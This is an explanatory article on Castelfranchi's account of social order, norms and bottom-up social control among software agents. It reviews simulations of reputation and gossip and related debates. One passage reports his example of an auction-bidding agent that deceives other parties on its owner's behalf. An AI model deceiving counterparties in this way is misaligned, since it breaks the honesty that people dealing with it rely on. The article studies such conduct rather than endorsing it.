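# Cristiano Castelfranchi on social order and bottom-up social control among artificial agents

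## What did Castelfranchi mean by social order, and why did he think designed rules could not secure it?

In research on artificial agents, social order is a stable, non-accidental pattern of interaction among programs or people that each pursue their own goals. Sociologists and economists have long studied it. It became a problem for engineers once they began building systems of many agents and could no longer dictate everything those agents did. In *Engineering Social Order* (2000), the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi argued that rules, security devices and central control would not be enough to keep order in such systems. The agents would also have to control one another through complaint, approval, sanction and informal norms. He called the paper introductory and said it offered no solution.

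Castelfranchi was born in Rome in 1944 and worked as a researcher at the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council from 1971 to 2001, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. His field is the cognitive theory of social action, and he says his guiding aim is to study goal-directed behaviour "as the root of all social phenomena".

The paper came out of a workshop in Berlin on 21 August 2000. In their announcement, APICe's *1st International Workshop on Engineering Societies in the Agents' World*, the organisers described many independent entities pursuing goals on people's behalf, and complained that most research focused on the single agent and neglected the society around it. The topics included "centralised vs. decentralised social control" and "design vs. self-organisation", which is more or less the debate Castelfranchi took up.

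He wrote the paper within ALFEBIITE, a European research project on "infohabitants", its word for the people, organisations and programs that would trade information over networks. CORDIS, the European Union's register of research projects, lists a planned year of psychological studies of trust, authority and reputation, a year of turning the results into formal specifications, and a year of testing them in a "society simulator". According to *ALFEBIITE*, a project page from LABSS, a laboratory of the National Research Council, distributed systems then relied on encryption, passwords and firewalls, and the project aimed to add trust, authority and reputation because the software was becoming more intelligent.

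### Agents that no single designer controls

An agent is a program or person that pursues goals with some independence from whoever set it to work, such as a program that bids for its owner in an online auction. A multi-agent system consists of several agents interacting, with no single program determining the whole course of events. The system is open if agents with different makers and interests can join and leave it.

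Artikis and Pitt (2008), in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, call a system open when outsiders do not know how its members work internally, the members need not share any measure of what is good for the whole, and nobody can predict their behaviour. A system with a fixed membership can meet all of these conditions. They matter more to Castelfranchi's argument than whether agents can join and leave, because they deprive a designer of control.

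Ghoroghi (2026) gives a current example in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, describing a building in which artificial agents act for occupants, owners, operators and regulators. The agents come from different vendors and have partly conflicting interests. Each may be safe when tested alone, but together they may still produce a harmful result that none of them chose.

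In such a system, each programmer designs a part, each agent has local goals and a partial view, and nobody knows the complete plan. Castelfranchi's problem is how to get a desirable and fairly predictable result anyway.

He compared this with Adam Smith's invisible hand. Smith's merchant intends only his own gain but unintentionally promotes the interest of society. Agents in an open system are in much the same position, and the comparison explains why order does not require anyone to have the whole system in mind. It is less helpful to an engineer, because Smith was explaining a benefit that he believed markets already produced, whereas an engineer has to produce the benefit deliberately, through agents that are not aiming at it.

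### What counts as order

Castelfranchi developed his notion of order in stages. In the weakest sense, order is regularity, meaning that someone who has seen part of a pattern can guess the rest. In a stronger sense, order is conformity to a rule. Something can easily be regular without following a particular rule. Books arranged by colour form a regular pattern, but a librarian who shelves by author will still consider them disordered.

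Whether a librarian considers a shelf orderly depends on what the librarian wants from it. In Castelfranchi's concept, social order likewise serves the interests of some agent or group, but not necessarily everyone's. Anyone who proposes to engineer it therefore has to say whose interests it should serve.

Social order can therefore be harmful. If a few selling agents settle into keeping prices high, and punish any seller that undercuts the rest, their pattern of interaction is stable, non-accidental and profitable for them. It is social order in the full sense, even though buyers pay more as a result. In a footnote to *Engineering Social Order*, Castelfranchi called the spreading identification of social order with cooperation "troublesome". He explained that in that paper he would use the term for order that an observer, a designer or the participants might judge desirable, but that the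 general concept was wider.

It is a little unclear how far the wider notion extends. The footnote defines social order as any sufficiently stable structure that the agents' actions reproduce or that some of them consciously orchestrate, without mentioning interests. A traffic jam that forms every morning at the same junction would seem to qualify under that wording, but it would fail the narrower test because it serves nobody's interests. The narrower notion is the useful one for an engineer.

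The last element is time. Castelfranchi used the term "dynamic social order" for arrangements that persist only because the participants keep repairing them, as opposed to those that persist because nothing disturbs them. When someone pushes into a queue, for example, the people behind object and the intruder goes to the back. They don't need a theory of how queues work, because the queue survives as a result of each person defending one place. Castelfranchi later put "dynamic social order" in the subtitle of *Formalising the informal?* (2003).

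If social order is a process of repair, a designer has to do more than set up an orderly state. The agents must be able to notice a disturbance and have some reason to act on it, and a rulebook doesn't give them that ability or that reason.

### Five approaches to order

Castelfranchi distinguished five ways of getting order in a society of agents:

- **Coordination infrastructure.** The designer shapes the medium through which agents act, so that it channels or blocks what they can do. Among the works he cited is one by Denti, Omicini and Toschi on coordination technology for agents on the Web.
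- **Social control.** Agents act on one another to bring about conformity to norms.
- **Organisation.** A designer or an authority divides the work in advance and assigns roles.
- **Shared minds.** Agents hold goals, plans or beliefs in common and cooperate because of it.
- **Spontaneous order.** A pattern arises from actions that aimed at something else. Here the ancestor is the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose essay on results "of human action but not of human design" is in the paper's bibliography.

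Castelfranchi held that the approaches are complementary and that "all of them must be exploited". He did not oppose rules or security devices, but he thought computer scientists were putting too much effort into rigid formal rules, constraining infrastructure and security devices, and were neglecting social control, especially the decentralised kind that agents exercise on their own initiative.

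### Barriers and norms

The argument depends on the difference between two ways of preventing an unwanted action, a barrier that makes it impossible and a norm that forbids it but leaves it possible.

Castelfranchi illustrated the difference with traffic and with a blocked tube. An agent that meets a blocked tube does not go through it, even if it knows no rule, has no respect for whoever blocked it and fears no penalty. Its reason, if it has one, is "I cannot". A row of concrete posts on a road works the same way, but a driver can cross a painted line. If the driver does not cross, the reason is "it does not suit me", because crossing looks dangerous, expensive or wrong. Incentives are like norms in this respect, since a fine or a reward changes what suits an agent but leaves the choice open.

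A piece of notation makes the distinction exact. Artikis and Pitt set it out in their account of "artificial social systems", an approach that Yoav Shoham, Moshe Tennenholtz and Yoram Moses developed in the 1990s. For an agent *i* in a situation *w*, let $\text{Able}_i(w)$ be the set of actions the agent is physically capable of, and $\text{Legal}_i(w)$ the set that the system's laws allow. The laws must leave the agent at least one action, and they may allow only what is physically possible:

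$$\text{Legal}_i(w) \subseteq \text{Able}_i(w)$$

A barrier reduces the set of actions an agent can perform, while a norm reduces only the set it is permitted to perform. Violations are the actions that remain possible but are forbidden. The literature calls the strategy of making every forbidden action impossible regimentation.

Barriers are dependable where they work, but they block good exceptions along with bad ones. A driver can cross a painted line to let an ambulance past, but can't cross a row of concrete posts. Following a norm requires much more of the agent, which has to know the norm, recognise that it applies and find some reason to follow it. This is why Castelfranchi's account needs cognitive agents, whose explicit beliefs and goals govern their actions.

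### Three illusions of control

Castelfranchi directed his criticism at three hopes, each of which he thought illusory when it stands alone.

One approach is total technical control, the hope of barring every unwanted act through infrastructure and security. But much bad conduct consists of permitted moves. A password restricts who may enter a market but doesn't affect whether those traders keep their promises. Castelfranchi's *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* gives the example of an agent sent to buy something at an online auction. Its owner does not want it to bid honestly what the item is worth if a lower bid might win. The agent therefore deceives on its owner's behalf, with valid credentials and intact software. Ghoroghi makes the same distinction between cyber-security, which concerns whether someone has compromised an agent, and trust, which concerns whether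 an uncompromised agent is worth relying on.

Designers might also use formal norms to cover what barriers cannot, stating obligations and prohibitions precisely so that agents can reason about them. Castelfranchi accepted formal norms as one instrument among several, and ALFEBIITE existed partly to produce a logic for them. But an agent can violate a norm however precisely it is written, so someone still has to notice the violation and respond.

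The third is the hope that the technology can be left as it is and placed in a human moral and legal setting, where owners answer for their programs and courts settle disputes. Castelfranchi thought this was also necessary but insufficient. The interactions that need ordering take place among the artificial agents, and a framework that reaches only their owners gives the agents no way to deal with each other's conduct. He wanted social control to operate among the agents as well as through the human institutions around them.

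### How much follows from openness and autonomy

Part of this argument is close to a deduction. The theory of artificial social systems guarantees that, if the laws are well designed, the system stays in acceptable states and each agent can reach its acceptable goals by legal means. This holds only as long as all the agents obey. In an open system, the designer knows that every agent will choose from $\text{Able}_i(w)$, because it has no alternative, but not that it will choose from $\text{Legal}_i(w)$. As Artikis and Pitt point out, Shoham and Tennenholtz themselves conceded that agents do not always follow the laws.

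Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein had made a sharper version of the point before Castelfranchi, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996). They objected that social laws assume whoever writes the laws also controls every agent completely. Without that control, obedience may not be stable, because an agent might do better by breaking the law even if everyone else obeys. Any scheme that takes compliance for granted therefore fails when agents are autonomous.

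It does not defeat designed rules in general, and here Castelfranchi's case is weaker. Zlotkin and Rosenschein responded by designing better rules, ones that self-interested agents would find it worthwhile to follow, which economists call mechanism design. Its best-known devices, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms, make truthful reporting the best policy for each participant whatever the others do. Under such a rule, an agent doesn't cheat because "it does not suit me", and no complaint or gossip is required. Ghoroghi starts from nearly the same premises as Castelfranchi, an open society with changing members and no shared aim, and concludes that such systems need "designed rules of encounter".

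Mechanism design has some proven limits. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each hold private information, no mechanism for trade between them can in general be efficient, balance its budget and leave both willing to take part. This result gives some support to Castelfranchi's scepticism about designed rules, though his own argument was different. Designers can still choose which of the three properties to give up.

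Open systems can have barriers too, because an agent can be free to decide and still be stopped before its decision takes effect. In one electronic auction that Artikis and Pitt describe, intermediary programs stood between the traders and the auction house and physically blocked forbidden actions. Ghoroghi proposes something similar for buildings. A "digital twin", a continuously updated model of the building, would check each command before it reached a valve or a switch, and a command that broke the rules would not execute. This is a research agenda rather than a working system, and Ghoroghi grants that the model would inherit errors from its sensors and its calibration. Even so, it shows that the case against barriers has to be made separately for each setting. Where every action passes through one gate that can recognise the forbidden ones, a barrier can make those actions impossible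 in an open system as well as in a closed one.

Artikis and Pitt nonetheless agree with Castelfranchi on the general policy. They think regimentation is rarely desirable, because a rigid system may discourage agents from joining, and not always practical, because the blocking device may fail. Both reasons are sensible, but how far they apply varies from one system to another, and neither follows from the concept of an open system.

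Castelfranchi's argument is weakest in its case for social control. He predicted that decentralised and autonomous social control "will be one of the most effective approaches", but he worded this as his own opinion, and the paper does not test it. The limits of technical barriers and laws do not show that agents policing one another will prevent what those measures miss. Openness may also weaken social control, because an agent that can leave at any moment can leave before others hear complaints about it.

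Castelfranchi allowed that some organisations can be designed by ordinary engineering methods, with their roles and procedures laid down in advance. Elsewhere, the designer cannot specify the order itself and has to work on the conditions under which it can form, such as what agents can observe of each other's conduct and how they can respond.

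## How is control from below supposed to work, and where do its norms come from?

Castelfranchi called the work of restoring order "social control". He meant any action by one agent that aims to make another conform to a norm, or that has that function. Such control requires that a norm exists, and that an agent can deviate from it and return to it under pressure.

Suppose a seller agent in an online market takes payment for a data set and fails to deliver it. If the market has no norm requiring sellers to deliver what they have sold, the buyer may be annoyed but has no standard to hold the seller to. If the market's software instead released the data automatically on payment, the seller could not deviate, and there would be nothing to control. If the seller has permanently lost the data, a complaint cannot get it delivered, though it might still get the buyer a refund.

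Castelfranchi divided control by who exercises it (a central authority, or the agents among themselves) and by whether they intend the effect. The seller could meet all four forms:

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Centralised** | The market's operator suspends the seller until it delivers. | The operator publishes every seller's delivery record to attract buyers. The seller's failures are now visible, so it starts delivering. |
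| **Decentralised** | The cheated buyer complains, and other buyers refuse to trade with the seller until it delivers. | Buyers who want their data on time each switch to another supplier. The seller loses orders and starts delivering, although nobody was trying to discipline it. |

Castelfranchi's examples of decentralised control include a victim who complains and passers-by whose presence deters a crime without their intending it. The victim may want only the goods or an apology, but anyone who hears the complaint also learns that the norm is in force.

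In his postulates, Castelfranchi distinguishes social order from social control and organisation, which are two of the ways to achieve it. In the closing summary of *Engineering Social Order*, he appears to say the opposite, that social order "does coincide" with control or organisation. Given the postulates, a "not" must have dropped out of the sentence.

### From following a norm to guarding it

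Decentralised control will be weak if only victims object, but a bystander has a less obvious reason to complain than, say, a cheated buyer. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, offered an explanation of why bystanders object, based on what he called goal-adoption. An agent adopts another's goal when it wants something because it believes the other wants it, and for as long as it believes so. It may do this out of kindness, for profit or because they share an aim.

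A norm, on this account, is a goal that someone has for a whole class of agents. Let *C* be the class of sellers and *A* the act of delivering what one has sold. A seller *x* that recognises the norm believes the following of some authority or group *y*:

$$\text{Bel}_x\big(\text{Goal}_y(\forall z \in C:\ \text{Does}(z, A))\big)$$

Since *x* is a seller, it concludes that it should deliver. But the goal it has adopted covers every seller. When another seller fails to deliver, *x* is disappointed as well as surprised, has a reason to object, and expects others to object too. It has usually also given something up to comply, and wants the others to do the same. In this way, an agent that was only subject to the norm begins to monitor whether others comply, and it issues the norm again when it objects.

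This is a plausible description of people, but it need not be true of a program. A programmer could easily write an agent that checks whether a norm applies to it, complies, and takes no interest in whether others comply. Even an agent that wants all sellers to deliver may not want it enough to spend time on it. Designers who rely on bystanders therefore have to build this concern into their agents or give them a way to learn it.

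### Norms that nobody issued

Someone still has to want the class of agents to behave in a certain way before anybody can adopt that goal. Castelfranchi's *Formalising the informal?* (2003) deals with normative relations that arise spontaneously. Normative relations are bonds between particular agents, such as rights, duties, permissions and commitments. The paper's catalogue keywords include tacit agreement, trust and permission, and Castelfranchi later cited it in connection with an example about a seat on a bus.

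A pregnant woman on a bus wants a man's seat, and no official rule entitles her to it. He acknowledges her right to the seat only if he gives it up because he agrees that she is entitled to it. She also gets the seat if he stands up because the bus has reached his stop, because he pities her, or because she offers him two dollars, but in those cases he has not acknowledged any right. She owes him gratitude if he acted out of pity, but nothing if he was respecting her right.

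Such a right needs no legislator, but it does need some kind of agreement between the two people. *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us*, which Castelfranchi wrote with Andrighetto, Tummolini and others, tries to show how people can reach one without communicating. In its running example, Alice wants to use Bob's car on Monday morning. Bob never drives on Mondays, so she counts on having the car and makes no other arrangement. Bob knows this, Alice knows that he knows, and he says nothing. On Monday morning he takes the car. Alice feels wronged, although Bob promised her nothing, and the argument is meant to show that she is right.

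It depends on what Alice can infer from Bob's silence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that he will leave the car and *S* his silence. By Bayes' theorem, her odds after observing the silence are

$$\frac{p(H \mid S)}{p(\neg H \mid S)} = \frac{p(S \mid H)}{p(S \mid \neg H)} \cdot \frac{p(H)}{p(\neg H)}$$

Suppose Alice starts with odds of four to one that Bob will leave the car, and that he is twice as likely to keep silent if he means to leave it as if he means to take it. His silence then raises her odds to eight to one. But Bob might be silent because he forgot, couldn't reach her or doesn't care, and Alice may have no idea how likely any of these is. Andrighetto and colleagues address this by appealing to confirmation bias, the human tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. They add a presumption that neither party is hostile to the other. Under those conditions,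 the natural reading of silence is "he would have told me if he were taking the car", and both Alice and Bob know this.

Both of them now understand Bob's silence as confirmation, so he has done more than fail to correct her. Andrighetto and colleagues invoke a Principle of Reliability, under which anyone who intentionally induces another person to rely on something, or actively allows it, owes that person a warning if it turns out to be false. If it is too late for a warning, Bob must leave Alice the car or compensate her for what she lost by counting on it. His silence also implies consent, since he would not let her rely on the car while intending to take it unless he were hostile.

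Conventions become prescriptions in the same way. The philosopher David Lewis defined a convention, roughly, as a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when a different regularity would have served as well. For example, when two strangers approach each other on a road, each relies on the other to keep right, each knows this, and neither does anything to correct the expectation. On this account, they have tacitly agreed to keep right, and each has a right to have the other keep the agreement. The general idea already appears in the title of a 2003 paper by Castelfranchi, Giardini and colleagues, *The Prescriptive Destiny of Predictive Attitudes*.

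Andrighetto and colleagues argue that the obligation matters even when people already have every reason to comply, as drivers do to keep right, because interests change. In their example, Alice and Bob go to the cinema together every Wednesday. Bob is secretly in love with her, and one Wednesday he gives up hope. He no longer has any reason of his own to go, but he would still wrong her by not turning up. The obligation protects her against his change of heart and entitles her to reproach him, which is an ordinary form of social control.

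The account is persuasive about friends, and about drivers who all want to avoid a collision, but it transfers less easily to an open system of artificial agents. Confirmation bias is an error, and a program that updates its beliefs correctly would not draw Alice's conclusion without some estimate of the likelihoods. The presumption of goodwill is a bigger difficulty. Andrighetto and colleagues left the shared value of non-hostility to future research, and it remained an assumption in the journal version, Tummolini, Andrighetto and colleagues (2013), *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us*. Traders with conflicting interests, some of them built to deceive, may not share that value. A designer could stipulate that a day's silence counts as acceptance, but the norm would then rest on a designed rule.

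The tacit-agreement account is also in tension with the 2013 paper *Cognitivizing "Norms"*, where Castelfranchi denied that norms rest on explicit or implicit agreement. He wrote there that the obligation "does not depend on our consent". A person can refuse to do what a norm requires but cannot cancel the duty. Perhaps tacit agreement explains what Bob owes Alice in particular, while the 2013 paper explains what everyone in a class owes to an authority or a group. That reading still does not explain how many agreements between pairs of agents become an impersonal norm that binds a newcomer who has agreed with nobody.

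### Why not just use incentives?

An engineer might instead attach a fine to every violation. Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, his long-standing collaborator on norms, discussed this option in the chapter *Are Incentives Good Enough for (Info)Social Order?* (2001). In *Cognitivizing "Norms"*, Castelfranchi argued at length against reducing norms to sanctions and incentives.

Castelfranchi's basic complaint is that incentives only change the priority of goals an agent already has. A fine makes one option less attractive, whereas a norm can give the agent a new goal, which it can hold as a duty without desiring it. He also thought that a norm prescribes a motive as well as an act. A soldier who carries out a general's order from friendship or for money has done what the general wanted but has not obeyed. By this standard, a seller that delivers only to avoid a fine conforms to the norm in what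 Castelfranchi called a "sub-ideal" way.

In this theory, sanctions serve mainly as messages. A person who punishes someone tells the offender that others noticed, that they disapprove and that the offender's reputation is at risk. People also send a message when they visibly follow a norm, because they confirm to others that it is still in force. Andrighetto and Castelfranchi (2013) wrote a separate paper on this idea, *Norm Compliance. The Prescriptive Power of Normative Actions*. Castelfranchi saw a paradox in people using punishment to teach one another to obey for reasons other than avoiding punishment.

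Castelfranchi's practical argument for wanting agents to comply from the right motive is stronger than the bare demand for it, which won't persuade an engineer who only needs the data delivered. An agent that complies only for fear of a fine will stop when it calculates that nobody is watching, whereas one that has internalised the norm monitors itself. Society then needs less surveillance and punishment, and such agents also help spread the norm. This argument counts against incentives that depend on somebody noticing the violation, but it has less force against mechanism design, where honesty is already the agent's best policy.

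Castelfranchi also kept incentives in the agent's decision. In his 2013 model, an agent first recognises a norm, then decides whether the norm applies to it, then forms a corresponding goal, and only then chooses whether to comply. In making that choice, the agent considers the probability and severity of punishment, the value it places on respecting the norm, and how it would feel about breaking it. An economist could put all of these into a utility function, and Castelfranchi had no objection to that in principle. *Through the Minds of the Agents* (1998) describes utility as an abstraction for choosing among an agent's real motives, which can be anything from profit to benevolence. He objected to the assumption that external rewards and penalties are the only motives worth modelling. How much the other motives contribute is an empirical question that his conceptual argument cannot settle.

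### How order gets back into the agents

Unlike the agents discussed so far, the passers-by who deter a crime don't know which norm they are defending, and they aren't trying to produce the order they help to keep. Castelfranchi's feedback problem is how such an overall pattern affects the agents so that they keep producing it. He illustrated it with a ring of dancers, a traffic jam and a market price.

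In a ring dance, each dancer holds two neighbours by the hand and moves with them. The circle affects each dancer through the pull on their arms, so nobody needs to have the circle in mind. A traffic jam also arises from people responding to their neighbours, but the drivers whose braking produces it would all like it to end. Some of them recognise the jam and turn off, which changes its course. A price affects traders almost entirely through their beliefs. They read the price, decide what to buy or sell, and thereby move it. The same agents could therefore sustain a pattern, suffer from it or keep adjusting it, depending on how it affects them and how they interpret it.

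How much of this has to pass through the mind was the subject of an exchange in the first issue of the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. The sociologist Michael Macy (1998), in *Social Order in Artificial Worlds*, started from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In a single round, the temptation to defect alone pays more than the reward for mutual cooperation, which pays more than mutual defection, which pays more than being the sucker who cooperates alone:

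$$T > R > P > S$$

Game theorists usually explain cooperation by repetition. Players who expect to meet again avoid cheating because they foresee retaliation. Macy thought this "shadow of the future" explained calculated deals but explained little of everyday order. People stand in line and take turns without thinking about it, much as they speak. He thought such habits come from "the lessons of the past," because people become more likely to reuse rules that have worked, and these rules spread to others.

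Castelfranchi accepted that consequences, including unforeseen ones, change how likely an action is to recur, but he disagreed about what they act on. In his model, they strengthen the beliefs and goals behind the action. The passers-by fit this model well, since they walk home along a street because they believe it is safe. Their presence deters thieves, though none of them intends this. Since nobody gets robbed, they go on believing that the street is safe and go on using it. The deterrence helps to reproduce the behaviour that causes it, which is what Castelfranchi meant by a function. A function need not be good. Leaving rubbish around was one of his examples of a behaviour that spreads, and visitors to a littered park may well conclude that one more wrapper makes no difference.

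Castelfranchi summed up his position by saying that cooperation emerges from "the reflex of the past in the mirror of the future". In his *Reply* (1998), Macy agreed in spirit but reversed the phrase to "the reflection of the future in the mirror of the past". He granted that people anticipate, noting that even a pigeon pressing a lever anticipates its food pellet. He also agreed that intentional actions can have collective results that nobody is aware of. But he argued that if those results sustain a behaviour, the actor's intended ends may not matter, and may be little more than rationalisations made up afterwards.

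Simulations by Macy and John Skvoretz gave Macy's position some support. Their agents met as strangers and had to learn which signs marked a trustworthy partner. Under certain conditions, cooperation evolved even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, so simulated agents can cooperate without reasoning about the future. Agents that do reason may still behave differently, and in some situations they should. A pedestrian who reads about a robbery can avoid the street that evening, while an agent that only repeats what has worked in the past will keep walking there until its experience gets worse. Castelfranchi conceded in a footnote that beliefs and goals could be described as a complex kind of rule, which brings the two positions even closer, but he still insisted on the need to model what those rules contain.

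In 2013 Castelfranchi gave habit an explicit place in his theory. He wrote that drivers stop at a red light automatically, and that social order requires only that they behave "as if" they had the norm in mind. He regarded the habit as a shortcut that usually starts from an understanding of the norm and can lead the driver back to it. If an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on, the driver remembers that crossing is prohibited and may decide that it is better to cross, whereas an agent with only the habit would stay stopped.

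By then he also doubted that people could ever fully understand the order they help to maintain. A child brushes its teeth to please its mother, who wants to prevent tooth decay, and Castelfranchi thought that citizens often obey governments in the same way, following many norms without knowing what they are for. He called this alienation and considered some of it unavoidable, because no individual can work through every collective problem. People who obey in this way hand their judgement to whoever makes the norms, and he warned that they have no guarantee that the norms serve the common good.

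## Do reputation and gossip make it pay to follow norms?

An agent that helps maintain social order from the bottom up must notice when others break a norm and get by while following a norm that they ignore. In Castelfranchi's theory, it has reasons to do both. How well it would fare is a quantitative question, which researchers have mostly studied by simulation.

The computational result that Castelfranchi cited for distributed control in *Engineering Social Order* concerns how agents notice failures in their team. In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, Kaminka and Tambe (2000) described teams of software pilots in a simulated battlefield that kept failing in ways no member detected. In one run, three helicopters were supposed to fly to a way-point, where two attackers would land while a scout went ahead to look for the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so it flew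 on with the scout. Human observers quickly spot this kind of mistake, but the software pilots missed it because each assumed that the others were following the same plan unless it heard otherwise.

Kaminka and Tambe had the agents infer each other's plans from visible behaviour, which is often ambiguous. The scout, for example, flies forward whether or not it has detected the way-point. If a monitor resolves the ambiguity by assuming as much agreement in the team as the behaviour allows, it raises no false alarms but misses some failures. If it assumes as much disagreement as possible, it catches every failure but also raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe proved that no fixed rule of this kind lets a single monitor avoid both errors.

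The team could disagree about its plan at the way-point in six ways. An attacker that monitored alone and assumed agreement detected four of them, but missed the two in which only the scout was following a different plan. The scout detected both because it could see whether the attackers had landed. Kaminka and Tambe then proved more generally that at least one member will detect each disagreement, and none will raise a false alarm, if two conditions hold. For any two plans, at least one "key agent" must behave visibly differently under each, and all members must watch the key agents.

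This supports Castelfranchi on detection, but a cooperative team is an easy case. A pilot that learns it has missed the way-point will land because it wants the mission to succeed, whereas a seller that has kept a buyer's money learns nothing new from being told so. The theorem also requires that different plans look different, but a cheat has good reason to look like an honest trader. Observers also need to know which plans the others might be following, which is hard in an open system.

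### Agents that steal food

Castelfranchi's own simulations dealt with agents whose interests conflict. He and Conte ran the first in 1995, and with Paolucci they added reputation and gossip in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (1998). Saam and Harrer rebuilt the model in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* (1999), as did Hales in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* (2002), and their descriptions agree on most of its design.

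Fifty agents live on a 10-by-10 grid with opposite edges joined. Each starts with a strength of 40. There are 25 items of food, each of which gives 20 units of strength, and whenever an agent eats one, another appears in a random cell. A move uses one unit and an attack uses four. Eating takes time, and others can attack an agent while it eats. A stronger attacker takes the food. Several agents can snatch the same item from each other without anyone eating it, so all of them would do better if they fought less.

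Agents look for free food first. If they find none nearby, they may attack, according to one of three rules:

- **Blind** agents attack any neighbour that is eating.
- **Strategic** agents attack an eater only if it is no stronger than they are.
- **Normative** agents follow a "finder-keeper" norm. Food that appears close to an agent belongs to that agent, and they do not attack an agent that is eating its own food.

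Each match lasted 2,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results of 100 matches. They recorded the agents' strength at the end, the standard deviation of strength between agents (a measure of inequality) and the number of attacks. When every agent followed the same rule, the original results were:

| Rule followed by all | Strength | Inequality | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
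| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Normative | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

Hales describes the strength figures as totals for the whole population, while Saam and Harrer describe them as averages per agent. They must be averages, because the model gave a standard deviation of 1,443. If 50 blind agents had only 4,287 units between them, the standard deviation could not exceed about 600, even if one agent held all the units.

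Agents under the norm ended up about 30% stronger than agents under blind aggression, and made a third as many attacks. The norm permitted those 3,018 attacks, because it allows an agent to take food from an eater that doesn't own it. The programmers had built the norm into the rule for attacking, so no agent could violate it.

The three rules ranked the same in both re-implementations as in the original model. In the original, all agents acted at once, so several could attack the same victim together. Saam and Harrer made them act in turn, while Hales picked them at random. The absolute figures changed a good deal. Normative agents averaged 7,405 in Saam and Harrer's version and 4,451 in Hales's, but in both they were still the strongest, the most equal and the least aggressive.

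### What gossip changed

The harder case is a society in which only some agents follow norms, so Castelfranchi and his colleagues mixed norm-followers with an equal number of strategic agents, which they called "cheaters". A norm-follower does not attack a cheater that is eating its own food, but a cheater attacks any norm-follower that is no stronger than itself. The norm-followers ended with less than half the cheaters' strength.

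In the next version, norm-followers remembered cheaters. If another agent attacked a norm-follower that was eating its own food, the victim permanently marked the attacker as a cheater. It then stopped respecting the attacker's property and treated the attacker as a strategic agent would. In the last version, norm-followers also gossiped, pooling their lists of cheaters when two of them met and neither had marked the other.

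The table gives the average strength of each group in the original experiments and in Hales's replication:

| Norm-followers' knowledge | Cheaters (original) | Norm-followers (original) | Gap | Cheaters (Hales) | Norm-followers (Hales) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,897 | 2,634 | 3,263 | 5,384 | 2,800 | 2,584 |
| First-hand only | 5,973 | 3,764 | 2,209 | 5,329 | 2,870 | 2,459 |
| With gossip | 4,968 | 4,734 | 234 | 4,317 | 3,880 | 437 |

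Gossip removed 89% of the gap that remained under first-hand reputation in the original and 82% in the replication, but it did not put norm-followers ahead in either. The remaining gap in the original is smaller than the usual variation between matches, about 300 for each group, so norm-followers may have won some matches. But an average over 100 matches varies only about a tenth as much, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

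So cheaters still did slightly better than compliant agents. Castelfranchi and colleagues concluded only that gossip may help to make normative behaviour "competitive" with cheating. They found that when agents did not exchange information, the compliant ones never did nearly as well as the cheaters, however crowded the grid was.

In the original, the average strength of the whole population barely changed, from 4,869 with first-hand reputation to 4,851 with gossip, and neither did the total number of attacks, which went from 4,426 to 4,448. Hales's figures also show a flat average, and slightly more attacks with gossip. Gossip moved strength from cheaters to norm-followers, who attacked more often because they knew of more cheaters, but it didn't make this society more peaceful or better fed. In *Reputation for Complex Societies*, Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), two of whom had worked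 on the original model, likewise describe the spread of reputation as a way of redistributing costs.

They add that gossip may indirectly push cheaters to obey the norm. That would be social control in Castelfranchi's sense, but the simulation could not show it because cheaters stayed cheaters whatever happened to them. Saam and Harrer objected that nobody in the model imposes the finder-keeper norm on the cheaters, so cheaters cannot really violate it, and an attack on them is hard to call a sanction. If anything, the norm-followers break the norm when they take a cheater's own food.

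Giardini and colleagues also say that gossip levelled the outcomes only when the two groups were equal in size. In some further runs of his extended model, Hales found that strategic agents did better when norm-followers were in the minority. He inferred that a small group of norm-followers could grow only if its members lived close together. This is a serious limitation for an engineer who hopes that order will start with a few well-behaved agents.

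### Judging whole groups

When agents track the reputation of individuals, they can't warn each other about a cheater until it has robbed someone. Hales tried to avoid these first thefts by letting agents judge groups. He divided the 50 agents into ten visible groups of five, and a norm-follower that was robbed once marked the thief's whole group as cheaters.

When each group contained only cheaters or only norm-followers, norm-followers who gossiped finally came out ahead, by 4,370 to 3,906. With two groups of 25, one for each type, their lead grew to 4,559 to 3,730. One victim's report was now enough to warn everyone about all 25 cheaters.

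Hales then swapped a single agent between the two groups. Each group's label was still right about 24 of its 25 members, but the norm-followers lost their lead, finishing at 3,993 against 4,146. The one cheater in the good group stole from a norm-follower, and the victim marked the whole group as cheaters. Norm-followers began to take food from one another, and each theft reinforced a bad opinion of the group. Soon both groups had bad reputations and nearly everyone was behaving strategically. When Hales assigned agents to ten groups at random, norm-following broke down the same way.

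This fragility comes partly from the design, since one offence permanently ruins a group's reputation. A system that weighed offences against good conduct, or let a group regain its reputation, might tolerate a few members who behave differently from the rest of their group. But with gossip, norm-followers clearly did best only when group membership predicted conduct perfectly.

### Peace among unequals

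Norm-followers in the basic model were stronger and more equal, and Saam and Harrer suspected that the equality depended on everyone starting equal. To test this, they added inheritance. From time to time two neighbours combined their strength, divided it between two offspring and died. When the children inherited equal shares, the finder-keeper norm still produced the most equal society. When one child received 90% and the other 10%, inequality under the norm rose to 11,392, compared with 7,662 under blind aggression.

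The norm still worked as its designers intended, since norm-followers remained the strongest on average and fought least. But it protected large fortunes as well as small ones, whereas blind agents robbed the rich too. Saam and Harrer traced the idea to Marx. The result is also a quantitative example of Castelfranchi's point that social order need not serve everyone.

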